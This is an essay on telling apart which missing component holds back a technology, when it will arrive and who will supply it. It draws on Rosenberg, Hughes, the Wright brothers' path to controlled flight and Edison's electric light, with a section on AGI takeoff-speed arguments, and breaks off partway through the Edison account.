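# Knowing which component is missing versus knowing when it will arrive

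## Three separate questions: which component, when, and who

Many technologies go years without working even though most of their parts do. Engineers can often identify the part they still lack, such as a lamp filament that lasts, a way to steer, or a cylinder with a true bore. A component is a part or capability that a working system needs, and a missing component is one whose absence keeps the system from working although the other parts are good enough. Some people make the same kind of claim about artificial intelligence (AI), where the missing component might be reliable reasoning or the ability to go on learning after training. Even if only one component is missing, it may not arrive soon.

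That inference conflates three questions. Identification means correctly saying which component is missing. Dating means forecasting when somebody will supply it. The solver is the first person or group to supply it.

Suppose the heating fails in a block of flats. The plumber may see at once that the circulation pump is broken but not know when a new one will arrive, or from whom, because every supplier is out of stock. A tenant who knows nothing about boilers may still predict the repair date well, because the last ten breakdowns were all fixed within two days, whatever had broken and whoever came. If only one firm in town services that make of boiler, the caretaker can say who will fix it before anyone has opened the casing. Nobody confuses these three questions when a boiler breaks, but people often confuse them when discussing new technologies. I suspect this is because the person who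 names the missing part is usually an expert, and it is easy to assume that someone who understands a technology can also predict its future.

### Why one bad part can spoil the whole

We can model a system's performance as the product of its components' qualities, each between 0 and 1.

| State of the system | Component qualities | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| One weak component | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.07 |
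| Same, with the good components perfected | 1, 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Same, with the weak component raised instead | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Two weak components | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.008 |
| Same, with one of the two raised | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.07 |

The components in the top row have an average quality of 0.7, yet the system performs at 0.07. Raising the weak component multiplies performance by nine, while perfecting the three good ones barely helps. Correctly identifying the weak component is therefore very useful to the people doing the work, even if they still don't know when a better one will arrive.

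Multiplication is appropriate only where the parts depend on one another. In a passage that appears in Invention & Technology's *How Did The Heroic Inventors Do It?*, Thomas Edison wrote that all the parts of his lighting system form, in a sense, one machine, and that the failure of one part "renders it inoperative for the purpose intended". Where a strong part can make up for a weak one, as a careful driver makes up for poor brakes, multiplication exaggerates the damage. The numbers, such as 0.1 for a filament, are only illustrative because nobody can measure them.

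The bottom two rows matter most for forecasting. If two components are at 0.1 and somebody correctly identifies one and spends years fixing it, performance rises ninefold, but only to 0.07, which is where the system with a single gap started. The machine still doesn't work because the diagnosis was correct but incomplete. The other weak part is a hidden component, a further missing component that nobody has noticed, usually because the known one masks it. A test of the whole machine fails whether one component is missing or several, so even a long run of failures doesn't show how many gaps there are. A forecaster who predicts when the known component will be fixed has therefore not predicted when the machine will work.

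In *The Direction of Technological Change*, Nathan Rosenberg (1969) describes what happened to lathes when cutting tools improved. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, Frederick W. Taylor and his associates showed tools made of a new alloy, high-speed steel, taking heavy cuts at 80 to 100 feet a minute. The previous limit in hard material had been 18 to 22. Shops that wanted those speeds soon found that their lathes, designed for the older carbon-steel tools, could not deliver them. The frames could not take the strain and the other moving parts could not run fast enough, which had not mattered at the old speeds. Makers redesigned the structure, transmission and controls, and over the following decade lathes grew so heavy that their beds reached the floor.

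### How engineers find the lagging part

The economist Rosenberg wanted to know why firms look for improvements in one place and not in another. Economists usually answered that firms invent to save money. Rosenberg agreed but thought this explained very little, because firms always want to save money on everything. A constant motive cannot account for "the particular sequence and timing of innovative activity".

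Rosenberg looked for the explanation in the machinery. When one part of an interdependent system improves, the parts around it lag behind, and engineers can see from the mismatch where to work next. Rosenberg called this mismatch a technical imbalance. A fine amplifier wired to a cheap loudspeaker is an example. In the English cotton industry, John Kay's flying shuttle sped up weaving until spinners could not keep pace. Inventors then sped up spinning so much that weaving capacity fell short, and Edmund Cartwright's power loom eventually made up the shortage. Rosenberg called such chains "compulsive sequences".

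Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, reached a similar idea by studying electric power. He used the term "reverse salient", which he defined in the *Invention & Technology* essay as a missing or inadequate component that restricts the development of the whole. In the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he traced the phrase to a college lecture on the battle of Verdun, where a bulge in the front line drew the French army's effort to one spot. He preferred it to "bottleneck", which he found too rigid for a front that advances unevenly and sometimes falls back. Because a component can only be behind relative to others, an inventor has to compare the parts of the whole system to find a reverse salient.

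The lagging part can therefore differ from one machine to another. The new cutting edge could handle more than the lathe could, but Rosenberg notes that on milling machines of roughly the same period, the cutters gave out long before the machine reached full power.

Both men explain well why people so often identify the missing component. Anyone in the trade can see the signs. When the inventor Elmer Sperry was starting out at twenty, he read the Patent Office's gazette to see where other inventors were concentrating. He chose arc lighting, where annual American patents rose from eight in 1878 to sixty-two in 1882. But a gap that everyone can see is open to many inventors, so it is hard to predict who will fill it. By the mid-1880s, informed inventors knew that alternating-current systems needed a motor. Invention & Technology lists five people who patented polyphase motors and generators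 (machines that run on several staggered currents) at almost the same time: Nikola Tesla, August Haselwander, C. S. Bradley, Jonas Wenström and Michael Dolivo-Dobrowolsky. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), such simultaneous solutions were frequent in the history that Hughes told in his book *Networks of Power*.

Sometimes the solution comes from people who were not working on the problem. In the 1890s, bicycle makers could shape the outside of a wheel hub faster than they could drill the inside, and the drill that closed the gap came from gun-barrel boring. A list of the firms working on a problem is also a poor guide to who will solve it, because such firms often fail. Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, calls their historical failure rates high and finds this hardly surprising.

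Neither account gives a date. Hughes and Rosenberg worked backwards, mostly from problems that somebody had already solved. Rosenberg acknowledged that historical examples by themselves prove nothing, and he described his cases as problems whose solutions "were within the capacity of society at the time". That is easy to say afterwards, but an engineer facing an unsolved problem doesn't know whether it is one of those.

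### Supplying the part from outside

You can check an identification before anyone has solved the problem properly by borrowing the part, buying it, faking it or having a person do its job, then seeing whether the rest of the system works. In the numerical model, this means setting one factor to 0.9 by hand. If performance rises to 0.66, the diagnosis was complete. If it rises only to 0.07, the system also lacks a component that the diagnosis missed.

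James Watt's steam engine needed a cylinder accurate enough for the piston to fit closely, and Watt searched for one for a long time. The cylinder of his first engine was tin, hammered to shape against a block of hardwood, with felt, paper and oiled rags stuffed into the gaps. The ironmaster John Wilkinson had a boring mill that could reach the required precision, and Rosenberg dates the commercial practicability of the steam engine from the use of that mill. The rest of Watt's design was already good enough when the accurate cylinder arrived, unlike the rest of the lathe when Taylor's steel arrived.

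The test requires a substitute for the missing component, and often none exists. The substitute may also contribute more than the tester intended. With AI, the usual substitute is a person who, for example, checks the system's reasoning or decides what it should do next. If the combination works, the system was missing something the person contributed. But people bring memory, judgement and common sense to a job whether or not anyone asks for them, so the test can make three missing components look like one. Even a clear result doesn't show when the missing component will be available. Watt could have used a borrowed cylinder to prove that boring was his problem and still not have known when he could buy one of his own.

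### Would the last piece make AI jump?

The step from 0.07 to 0.66 also illustrates an argument usually made about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. If nearly everything is in place and one factor is near zero, performance leaps as soon as somebody supplies that factor, and the leap is hard to predict from the whole system's earlier performance.

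*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, published by the research group AI Impacts in 2018, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure well above its past trend. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. In 2007, chess programs made a jump equal to a little over five years of progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare on measures that people care about. The group had verified about five across all of technology and found several other likely cases, but had not finished searching. It left out first appearances because they are uninformative. The first scooter of a given brand, for example, represents infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters.

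People who expect a jump anyway disagree about what the last piece would be like. In the "missing gear" view, it is small. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a page on an AI safety wiki, says it might be only a minor design tweak, and that the jump comes from what the tweak completes. The page quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and the best-known advocate of abrupt change, on how removing a few simple gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2%. In the "secret sauce" view, described on the companion page *Secret sauce for intelligence*, intelligence is fundamentally simple, progress comes in a few large lumps, and the final piece is a big insight. Yudkowsky's writings sometimes fit one view and sometimes the other.

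For a forecaster, a small missing component is very different from a large missing insight. Many teams might stumble on a small component, so the one that finds it could be whichever is a week ahead. A large insight is hard even to identify. Saying that a deep idea about intelligence is missing adds little to saying that something necessary is missing, and describing the idea in any detail would require having most of it already.

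The favourite evidence for either version is the gap between chimpanzees and humans, which opened quickly by evolutionary standards and had enormous consequences. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects more gradual progress, replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a simple change could have a huge effect there, whereas AI developers constantly select for usefulness and would already have made any easy change that helped. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared evolution to a company that forgot to have a sales department. Such a company could go from selling almost nothing to selling millions of units overnight, but only because its chief executive had ignored the obvious for years. Alexander concluded that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight, which seems right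 to me. The economist Robin Hanson made a separate objection, that innovation in general consists overwhelmingly of small gains, and AI Impacts added that society has invented plenty of simple things without large jumps.

AI Impacts also had a reply based on investment. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once they passed 500 metres a second. Makers would spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed, so the leap in speed would bring no comparable leap in value for money. This is ingenious, but it may assume that people know where the threshold is, a doubt rightly raised in a note on *Missing gear for intelligence*. Makers can't direct money at a component they don't know is missing, so the missing components most likely to cause a surprise are the ones nobody has identified.

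A further argument, "uneven skills", doesn't depend on any special theory of intelligence. To replace a person at a task, a machine must reach some minimum on every skill the task requires. By the time it reaches the last minimum, it will probably be far above human level on other skills. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars. By the time they are safe enough in all conditions to go on sale, they may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly. The premise of uneven skills still describes AI fairly well. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) starts from the observation that current systems are significantly better than humans in some dimensions of intelligence and weaker in others.

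AI Impacts gave two replies. First, by the same argument, large jumps should occur whenever one kind of process replaces another, but they are rare. The second and stronger reply is that a machine seldom has to replace a person all at once, because a person can supply the missing skill in the meantime. Drivers already navigate by computer, for example, so self-driving cars will bring no leap in navigation. In the numerical model, the machine alone scores 0.07, while the machine with a human helper has scored 0.66 for some time. When the machine acquires the missing skill, the quality of the work hardly changes, but the work takes fewer human hours.

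The group admitted that if a computer is very fast but cannot drive safely, its speed doesn't help a human driver. I think this exception is broader than it looks, because it covers any case where the machine's advantage is being fast, cheap or numerous, and a human helper takes that advantage away. A thousand copies of a program working through the night can't each have a minder. So the reply works only where a person can fill the gap without losing too much of the machine's advantage. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who applies Hughes's term to AI in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, does expect the whole system to jump forward when a laboratory suddenly fixes a reverse salient. He also observes that laboratories put effort into weaknesses of this kind, and that mathematical ability improved rapidly once it had become an obvious barrier. AI Impacts found none of the arguments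 for a large discontinuity convincing and called the question open.

### What experts know before an advance

Even if experts usually know what is missing, they may not know how it will arrive. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, which draws on several years of research at AI Impacts, Rick Korzekwa (2022) found that experts disagreed substantially about which methods would work until one did. The team behind the first transatlantic telegraph cable disagreed about how signals travel along very long wires. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project expected the atomic bomb to fail entirely. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser thought the winning design was viable. Penicillin was delayed by ten years, largely because of doubt and misunderstanding about its chemistry and its use in treatment.

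Yet these people, in Korzekwa's phrase, "mostly knew what they didn't know", and they agreed on the outline of the problem. The disputes over penicillin were about its solubility, its stability and how well it worked in patients. Nobody disputed that the mould was making something that stopped bacteria. They had a reasonably good idea of which component was missing, but when it would arrive and who would supply it were still wide open.

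His other patterns affect what would count as an arrival date. The first version of a new technology is almost always terrible, though the atomic bomb is his clearest exception. That telegraph cable took a whole day to carry the text of a couple of short messages and failed for good after three weeks, so two honest forecasters could disagree about whether transatlantic telegraphy had arrived. Improvement then tends to be fast. The maximum intensity of artificial light had doubled about every ten years since 1800, but after the first laser it doubled every six months for over fifteen years. Lesser-known advances also tend to come shortly before the famous one, often after a long period of stagnation.

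Korzekwa had not checked these patterns rigorously, and he put the chance that at least one was mostly wrong at roughly 50%. His sample leaned towards technologies that people had proposed as examples of sudden progress. It also consisted of successes, so it cannot show how often experts agree on a gap that nobody ever fills. He later acknowledged to readers that flight may be an exception to the claim about experts. His tentative impression was that everyone was still pretty confused about it in 1903, the year the Wright brothers flew.

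## Flight control: the right component and a date wrong by decades

On 18 September 1901, Wilbur Wright, a bicycle maker from Dayton, Ohio, told the Western Society of Engineers in Chicago that the flying machine still lacked a means of balancing and steering. *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901) sorts the difficulties into three groups: building wings that would hold a machine up, producing the power to drive it through the air, and balancing and steering it in flight. He thought the first two were solved "to a certain extent", since experimenters could already build wings that would carry an engine and an engineer, and engines and propellers light enough to drive those wings. Once somebody had worked out balance and steering, he said, the age of flying machines would have arrived, because "all other difficulties are of minor importance".

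Wilbur Wright correctly identified control as the missing component and went on to supply it. Yet in 1908 he admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew on 17 December 1903.

### Fifty years, a lifetime or a thousand years

The familiar versions of Wilbur Wright's fifty-year prediction all come from later memory, and they differ. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* takes the figure from the speech Wilbur gave when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France in Paris on 5 November 1908. He added that the mistake had shocked him so much that he had refrained from all prediction since. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's chronology, *Wilbur and Orville Wright*, confirms the banquet and the medal but does not quote the speech. Quotewise, another collection, words the confession slightly differently but gives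 the same number.

Wilbur also left a written account of the prediction. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes him, without giving a date, as recalling a prediction that men would sometime fly, "but that it would not be within our lifetime". Orville remembered a much stronger prediction. In *The Wright Brothers* (1943), a biography that Orville checked in manuscript, Fred Kelly writes that Wilbur declared on the way home from North Carolina that man would not fly within a thousand years. Time prints the thousand-year remark as a direct quotation from 1901.

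Wilbur himself gave both the fifty-year and the lifetime versions, which mean much the same for men of thirty-four and thirty. The thousand-year version came from his brother, was printed four decades later, and sounds like an exclamation. The safest reading is that Wilbur privately expected flight to take decades. He was disappointed and on his way home when he made the remark, so it wasn't a careful forecast, but few people alive had better evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky later used it to argue that even the people closest to a breakthrough may think it is far off.

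The brothers left their camp on 20 August 1901 and reached Dayton on the 22nd, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Four weeks later Wilbur told the engineers that only one feature had to be worked out before the age of flying machines could begin, but he gave them no date.

### Why balance came first

Wilbur had learned to focus on balance from Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who made about two thousand glides from hillsides before a fall killed him in 1896. Gravity took the place of a motor in these glides, but balance was still a problem. In the lecture, Wilbur credited Lilienthal as the first to understand that balancing was the first of the great problems, not the last.

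To balance a glider, the pilot must keep its centre of gravity in line with its centre of pressure, the point through which the lift on the wings acts. The centre of pressure moves whenever the wind shifts or the wing tilts, and Lilienthal compensated by swinging his body. Wright and Wright (1908) explain in *The Wright Brothers' Aeroplane* that this could never work on a large machine, because the pilot's weight and reach are limited while the forces that upset the machine grow with wing area and wind speed.

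Lilienthal had also had very little practice. The Wrights estimated that he had spent about five hours in the air over five years, about ten seconds at a time. Wilbur pointed out that nobody would send a cyclist through a crowded city street after that little training. The brothers planned to find a windy beach, hold a glider in the air on a rope like a kite, and practise on board for hours at a time.

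An aircraft can turn about three axes. In pitch the nose goes up or down, in yaw it swings left or right, and in roll one wing tip rises while the other drops. The National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have* explains that earlier experimenters had rudders for yaw and elevators for pitch but had given little thought to roll. Many hoped to build a machine that would level itself. Wilbur Wright watched buzzards twist the tips of their wings to balance, and in July 1899, while serving a customer in the bicycle shop, he twisted an empty inner-tube box. Its top and bottom stayed parallel while its ends turned to different angles.

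The brothers built a two-winged kite that twisted in the same way, then a glider. When the pilot pulled the wires, the wings on one side met the air at a steeper angle and lifted more, while those on the other side met it at a shallower angle and lifted less, so the machine rolled. The brothers called this wing warping. Because the correcting force came from the wind, it grew with the force that had upset the machine.

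### A third of the expected lift

Wilbur's ranking depended on wings being nearly good enough, but his own lecture contained evidence that they weren't. According to Lilienthal's tables, the 1900 glider should have carried a man in a wind of about 21 miles an hour with its wings at an angle of 3 degrees to the air, but it needed about 25 miles an hour and an angle closer to 20 degrees. For 1901 the brothers nearly doubled the wing area, to 308 square feet, and Wilbur reported that the lift was still "scarcely one-third of the calculated amount".

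The calculation multiplies four quantities:

lift = k × S × V² × C

Here S is the wing area in square feet and V is the wind speed in miles per hour. Smeaton's coefficient, k, is the force in pounds that a wind of one mile per hour exerts on a square foot of flat plate facing it squarely. C is the wing's lift as a fraction of the force on a flat plate of the same area facing the same wind squarely. Lilienthal's tables gave C for each angle.

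| Quantity | Figure used in 1901 | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed V, miles an hour | 17 | 14.8 |
| Smeaton's coefficient k | 0.005 | 0.0033 |
| Lift fraction C at 3 degrees | 0.545 | 0.363 |
| Wing area S, square feet | 308 | 308 |
| Lift, pounds | 243 | 81 |

The glider and its pilot weighed 240 pounds, so the design was just right on paper. With the corrected figures it could not lift even its own 100 pounds, as the brothers found on the beach. Two of the corrections come from the lecture, where Wilbur judged that his wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent high and that Lilienthal's fraction was nearly 50 per cent too large. The third is the value of k that, according to the National Park Service, the brothers settled on that autumn. Together the three corrections give almost exactly a third, but this is partly luck, because each was rough and Wilbur listed a further loss from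 setting one wing above the other.

Good wings were therefore a hidden component. Nobody had noticed they were missing because, as far as the Wrights knew, nobody had measured the lift of a full-size machine before. The lack of lift also delayed their work on control, the missing component they did know about. They could not hover on a rope in ordinary winds, so instead of hours of practice they got about two minutes of free gliding in the whole 1900 season.

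The 1901 wings also caused trouble in pitch. Wilbur had to lie nearly a foot further back than planned before the glider would fly at all, and then it swooped up and down. The brothers had assumed that the centre of pressure would keep moving forward as the wing's angle to the wind decreased. On their deeply curved wing, it moved forward only until the wing reached a certain angle, then moved quickly backwards, so the front elevator was making matters worse. They flattened the wing ribs with wires and regained the control they had had before.

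The Wrights' wind tunnel tests owed a good deal to chance. Octave Chanute, a retired railway engineer who had surveyed the whole field and befriended the brothers, invited Wilbur to speak to the Western Society of Engineers, where he was president. Wilbur was about to refuse, but his sister Katharine, by her own account, nagged him into going. In Chicago he attacked the accepted figures, and Orville, back in Dayton, began to worry. According to Kelly, Orville built a crude wind tunnel from an old box to make sure that the eminent scientists were wrong and not the Wrights. Wilbur toned down his criticisms before the lecture was printed in December. Kelly doubts that the brothers would have done any tunnel tests without the speech.

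The brothers then built a better tunnel, a wooden box six feet long and sixteen inches square with a fan at one end. Inside, they compared model wings with flat plates on a balance made of bicycle-spoke wire and hacksaw blades. Since the same wind struck both, the comparison gave the lift fraction without their having to know the wind's speed. They tried about two hundred shapes that autumn and winter and measured a few dozen of them systematically.

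The tests showed that long, narrow wings lift better than short, deep ones of the same area, and that experimenters had been curving their wings too much. The 1902 glider had about the same area as its predecessor, but its span was roughly six times its front-to-back depth, up from three times. Kelly puts its efficiency at about twice that of any earlier glider, so it would have needed less than half the power to keep flying.

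### The turn that went the wrong way

Control was also less complete than Wilbur had told the engineers. Late in the 1901 season he warped the wings to make a left turn. The glider banked left as it should, but then began to swing right. He levelled it and landed in a hurry.

To bank left, the pilot raises the right wing by giving it a steeper angle. This increases the wing's lift, but also its drag, the air's resistance to its forward motion. The drag holds the right wing back and swings the nose to the right, an unwanted effect pilots now call adverse yaw. The wing also loses lift as it slows, and if it slows enough, it will sink instead of rising.

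Kite tests could not have revealed the reversed turn because, as Kelly explains, the ropes held both wings at the same speed through the air however much their drag differed. The ropes did what a rudder would have done, so the control system seemed complete even though it lacked one. Wilbur left the reversed turn out of the printed lecture and concluded there that tails, "both vertical and horizontal, may with safety be eliminated".

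A year later the glider had a tail made of two fixed upright fins. When the nose swung to one side, the air hitting the fins was supposed to push it straight again. This worked most of the time, but on about one glide in fifty the machine tipped, slid sideways and spun as it drove a wing into the sand, which the brothers called "well-digging".

Orville worked out the reason while lying awake after too much coffee. If the pilot was slow to correct a tilt, the glider slid towards its low wing. The air then struck the fins from the low side and swung the nose further that way, which slowed the low wing still more. A fixed fin could not help, because the pilot needed pressure on the opposite side. Orville proposed a rudder that could turn. Wilbur suggested joining its wires to those that warped the wings, so that one movement of the pilot's hips worked both. The brothers also replaced the two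 fins with one.

The Wright brothers made 375 flights in six days with the altered glider, the longest covering 622 feet, according to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Flew*. They included the linked controls in the patent application they filed in March 1903. Even then, the machine had faults they did not recognise. The forward elevator made it unstable in pitch, and the drooping wing tips tended to make it tighten its turns into a spiral, a problem they did not overcome until 1905.

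Invention & Technology calls control, the component Wilbur named, the most important problem and everything else secondary. Kelly stresses that the Wrights' system of control would not have brought success without the wind tunnel. The first view is closer to the truth, because a builder with money can add power until even an inefficient wing lifts, but no amount of power makes up for being unable to steer. The Wrights could not afford that much power, so they also needed good lift data.

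### Propellers, an engine and a broken shaft

In the autumn of 1902 Wilbur wrote to his father that "the flying problem is really nearing its solution". Lift and control were both working by then, and this forecast was a good one, unlike his forecast of 1901, although the brothers still had surprises to come.

Ships had used propellers for a century, so the Wrights planned to borrow the marine engineers' theory and put in figures for air. But the marine engineers had no theory that the Wrights could use, because they chose propellers by trial and error. The brothers could not work that way and had to design from calculation, treating the propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral. The air, the machine and the blades all moved at once, and the brothers argued for months about how to account for this. Wright and Wright recall that they often persuaded each other to switch sides and so still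 disagreed. Their first propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Hiram Maxim or Samuel Langley, two better-funded experimenters, had obtained.

The engine was easier, although the Wrights couldn't buy a suitable one. On 3 December 1902 they wrote to nearly a dozen manufacturers, and most replied that they were too busy. One offered a motor, but the brothers didn't believe its stated power. They built their own with Charlie Taylor, the mechanic who looked after their shop. It weighed 170 pounds with its accessories and gave about 12 horsepower once warm. They learned long afterwards that an engine of its size should have given about twice as much, but theirs was enough because the wings and propellers were so good.

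At Kitty Hawk that autumn, the Wrights found that the machine weighed over 75 pounds more than they had allowed for. Luckily, the propellers produced over 50 per cent more thrust than expected. Then the hollow propeller shafts kept cracking, and Orville went back to Dayton to make solid ones. Invention & Technology gives the shafts as the main reason the first attempt was delayed until mid-December.

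On 14 December Wilbur raised the nose too sharply and came down after less than four seconds. Three days later the brothers made four flights. The first lasted twelve seconds, and the last covered 852 feet in 59 seconds against a strong wind. A gust then rolled the machine over and wrecked it. A stricter forecaster might not count flight as achieved until October 1905, when the brothers stayed up for more than half an hour and covered about twenty miles. Measured against either date, the fifty-year estimate was wrong by more than four decades.

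### The people who put power first

In his introduction to Wright's 1901 lecture, printed with Wright's text, Chanute said that engineers who had looked into flight soon decided that the great obstacle was the lack of a light enough motor. Fifteen years earlier, the lightest steam engine was a marine engine that weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. A locomotive weighed 200 pounds per horsepower, and a gas engine weighed much more than the marine engine. By 1901 builders had brought steam down to 10 pounds and gas to between 12½ and 15. Chanute said the status of flight was "very greatly changed" and the next problem was stability. In Hughes's terms, the reverse salient had moved. The engineers had probably been right in the 1880s, but some people kept working from their diagnosis after it was out of date.

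Maxim, who had made his name with the machine gun, was one of them. According to the National Park Service, he believed that a light engine was the only significant thing left to invent. He spent about $100,000 on an 8,000-pound machine with steam engines of some 360 horsepower. In 1894 he ran it along rails, with a second set above to hold it down. At 36 miles an hour the air carried its whole weight. On the last run the machine tore up about 100 feet of the upper track and broke when it dropped back to the ground. Wilbur cited this machine as proof that wings and power were good enough, although the printed lecture misdates it to 1884.

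Clément Ader, a French electrical engineer, got an engine down to about 7 pounds per horsepower in 1897, but his machine balanced so badly that the French army stopped paying for it.

Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, flew steam-driven models for about three-quarters of a mile in 1896. With $25,000 from the American government and the prospect of another $25,000, he set out to build a larger version that could carry a man. The Wrights disliked this approach, which Orville later described as "mounting delicate and costly machinery on wings which no one knew how to manage".

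Soon after the first flights, Chanute (1904) wrote in *The Popular Science Monthly* that Maxim, Ader and Langley had all failed simply because their machines lacked stability. That fits Maxim and Ader well but Langley less so, because a few lines later Chanute himself blamed Langley's launching gear and allowed that the machine might not be worthless. None of the three machines had so much power that its failure disproved the old diagnosis, but Maxim's came close. It had enough power to leave the ground nine years before the Wrights did, and it was no nearer to being useful.

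### Could engine weights have given the date?

Control may have been the right component to work on but a poor guide to when flight would arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2021 that trends in engines could have predicted the date better than the control problem could. Engine weight in pounds per horsepower was measurable and falling, but nobody in 1895 could measure how much of the control problem had been solved.

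Chanute's figures allow a rough test. If the weight of steam engines fell by a constant proportion each year, from 60 pounds per horsepower in 1886 to 10 in 1901, it halved about every six years. The Wrights asked their suppliers for an engine of no more than 20 pounds per horsepower, which steam engines on that trend reached in about 1895. A machine with wings half as efficient, roughly like everyone else's, would have needed twice the power from the same weight of engine, or 10 pounds per horsepower, which steam engines reached in 1901. The trend therefore gives a date two to eight years too early, while Wilbur's estimate was about forty-eight years too late.

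That is a good result for such a crude method, but it relies partly on hindsight. The threshold of 20 pounds came from the Wrights' wings and propellers, and nobody could have known it before 1902. A more serious problem is that forecasters can use engine weight to estimate only the earliest date at which powered flight is possible. Ader's engine was light enough in 1897, and several builders had made motors of 9 pounds per horsepower by the time of the 1901 lecture. Flight still had to wait for somebody to solve control, and nobody could have predicted from the engine figures whether that would take six years or several decades.

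Learning to control a glider never required an engine. George Cayley, an English experimenter, tested full-size gliders in 1849 and 1853, so in principle somebody could have worked out wing warping half a century before anyone did. But Chanute said that engineers had avoided flight until recent years, and Orville remembered 1885 to 1900 as a period of unprecedented activity. If light engines drew capable people into the field, the engine trend also loosely predicted when somebody would work on the control problem.

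The argument is plausible, but one case can't establish it, and it doesn't fit the two most important people well. Lilienthal had been building wings since he was a boy, and the Wrights took up the subject after reading of his death. Wilbur did rely on the engine trend, though to a lesser extent. He left engines alone at first because he expected the motor-car industry to have a suitable one by the time he needed it, and he was essentially right.

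Chanute had all of these figures in September 1901, and he drew from them "some hope" that man would eventually fly, for limited purposes. The figures could have supported a bolder forecast, but it took hindsight to know which trend to focus on.

### Whom to back in early 1903

Anyone choosing by reputation and money would have picked Langley. He was one of the best-regarded astronomers in the country, his models had flown, and he had government backing. The Wrights had a bicycle shop, and James Tobin, a historian quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *To Fly!*, describes them as just two of many tinkerers, scientists and adventurers.

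Most of the public probably expected nobody to succeed. According to Wright and Wright, Langley was working in secret by then, and after so many failures and deaths people classed believers in flight with the inventors of perpetual motion. In a 1909 deposition quoted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, Wilbur recalled that when people wanted to call something impossible, they said a man might as well try to fly.

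An observer who accepted Wilbur's diagnosis could choose better among the contenders by asking who had the most practice at controlling a machine in the air. Langley had flown only models. Lilienthal was dead, as was Percy Pilcher, the English engineer who followed him, and Chanute, now past seventy, had largely given up his own experiments. The Wrights had made nearly a thousand glides in September and October 1902. Knowing the missing component was therefore more useful for predicting who would solve the problem than when. But the observer also had to know about those glides, and few people did. Chanute knew, and he already believed that the brothers understood flight far better than anyone else. The lecture was public, and the Smithsonian, which Langley headed, reprinted it in its annual report for 1902.

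Langley's first attempt to launch his full-size machine failed on 7 October 1903. Two days later *The New York Times* published an editorial that people still quote as the worst forecast in the history of aviation. The writer reasoned from the evolution of birds. If a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to fly well, and a bird with none needed ten thousand, mathematicians and mechanics working together might produce a real flying machine in "from one million to ten million years".

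The editorial's date was a joke, and it is unfair to score it as a forecast. But the same sentence, which IFLScience reproduces, includes a less often quoted condition that engineers meanwhile get rid of the existing relation between weight and strength in inorganic materials. So the editorial also named the wrong missing component. The Wrights were already in camp at Kitty Hawk, assembling a machine made largely of wood, wire and cloth.

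## Electric lighting: a component redefined during the search and promised too early

Thomas Edison made the opposite mistake from Wilbur Wright by predicting success too early. In September 1878 he told a New York newspaper that he had solved the problem of electric lighting and would show the public his lights within a few weeks. He had no lamp fit to show until November 1879, and a power station of the kind he described did not open in New York until September 1882. In the meantime he changed his mind several times about what the missing component was.

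### Lamps that were too bright and lamps that burned out

Inventors in the 1870s knew two ways of getting light from electricity. One was the arc lamp, in which current jumps between two pieces of carbon and makes a blinding spark. Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light* puts its brightness at perhaps four thousand candlepower, compared with ten or twenty for an ordinary gaslight. Arc lamps suited lighthouses, streets and large workshops, but nobody could make one dim enough for a parlour. Engineers called making many small lights from one current "subdividing" the electric light.

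In an incandescent lamp, the current heats a solid burner, or filament, until it glows. Such a lamp can be made as dim as needed, but the early ones did not last. Platinum doesn't burn in air, but it gives useful light only when it is close to melting. Carbon can get much hotter without melting, but it burns away if exposed to air.

Platinum and carbon lamps were both old by Edison's time. *History of the Incandescent Lamp* (Howell and Schroeder, 1927) records a platinum lamp from 1820 and a carbon lamp with a vacuum from 1845. J. W. Starr, the American who invented the carbon lamp, died at sea the next year, aged twenty-five. In July 1859 Moses Farmer lit the parlour of his house in Salem, Massachusetts, with strips of platinum.

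A lasting filament would have been little use to any of them, because their current came from batteries and was very expensive. When William Grove lit an auditorium with platinum lamps in 1840, the current cost several hundred dollars a kilowatt-hour by Howell and Schroeder's estimate, compared with about eight cents when they were writing. Michael Faraday invented the dynamo, which turns motion into current, in 1831, but dynamos weren't commercially practical until about forty years later. Until then, household electric lighting lacked at least two components, a practical lamp and an affordable source of current, but by 1878 only the lamp seemed to be missing.

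### "In a few weeks"

Edison was thirty-one and famous for the phonograph when he visited William Wallace, a Connecticut brass founder who had built an arc-lighting system. Wallace had eight lamps burning at once, each as bright as 4,000 candles. Edison saw that nobody had yet made the light small enough for a private house. He went home to Menlo Park, New Jersey, and experimented for several days.

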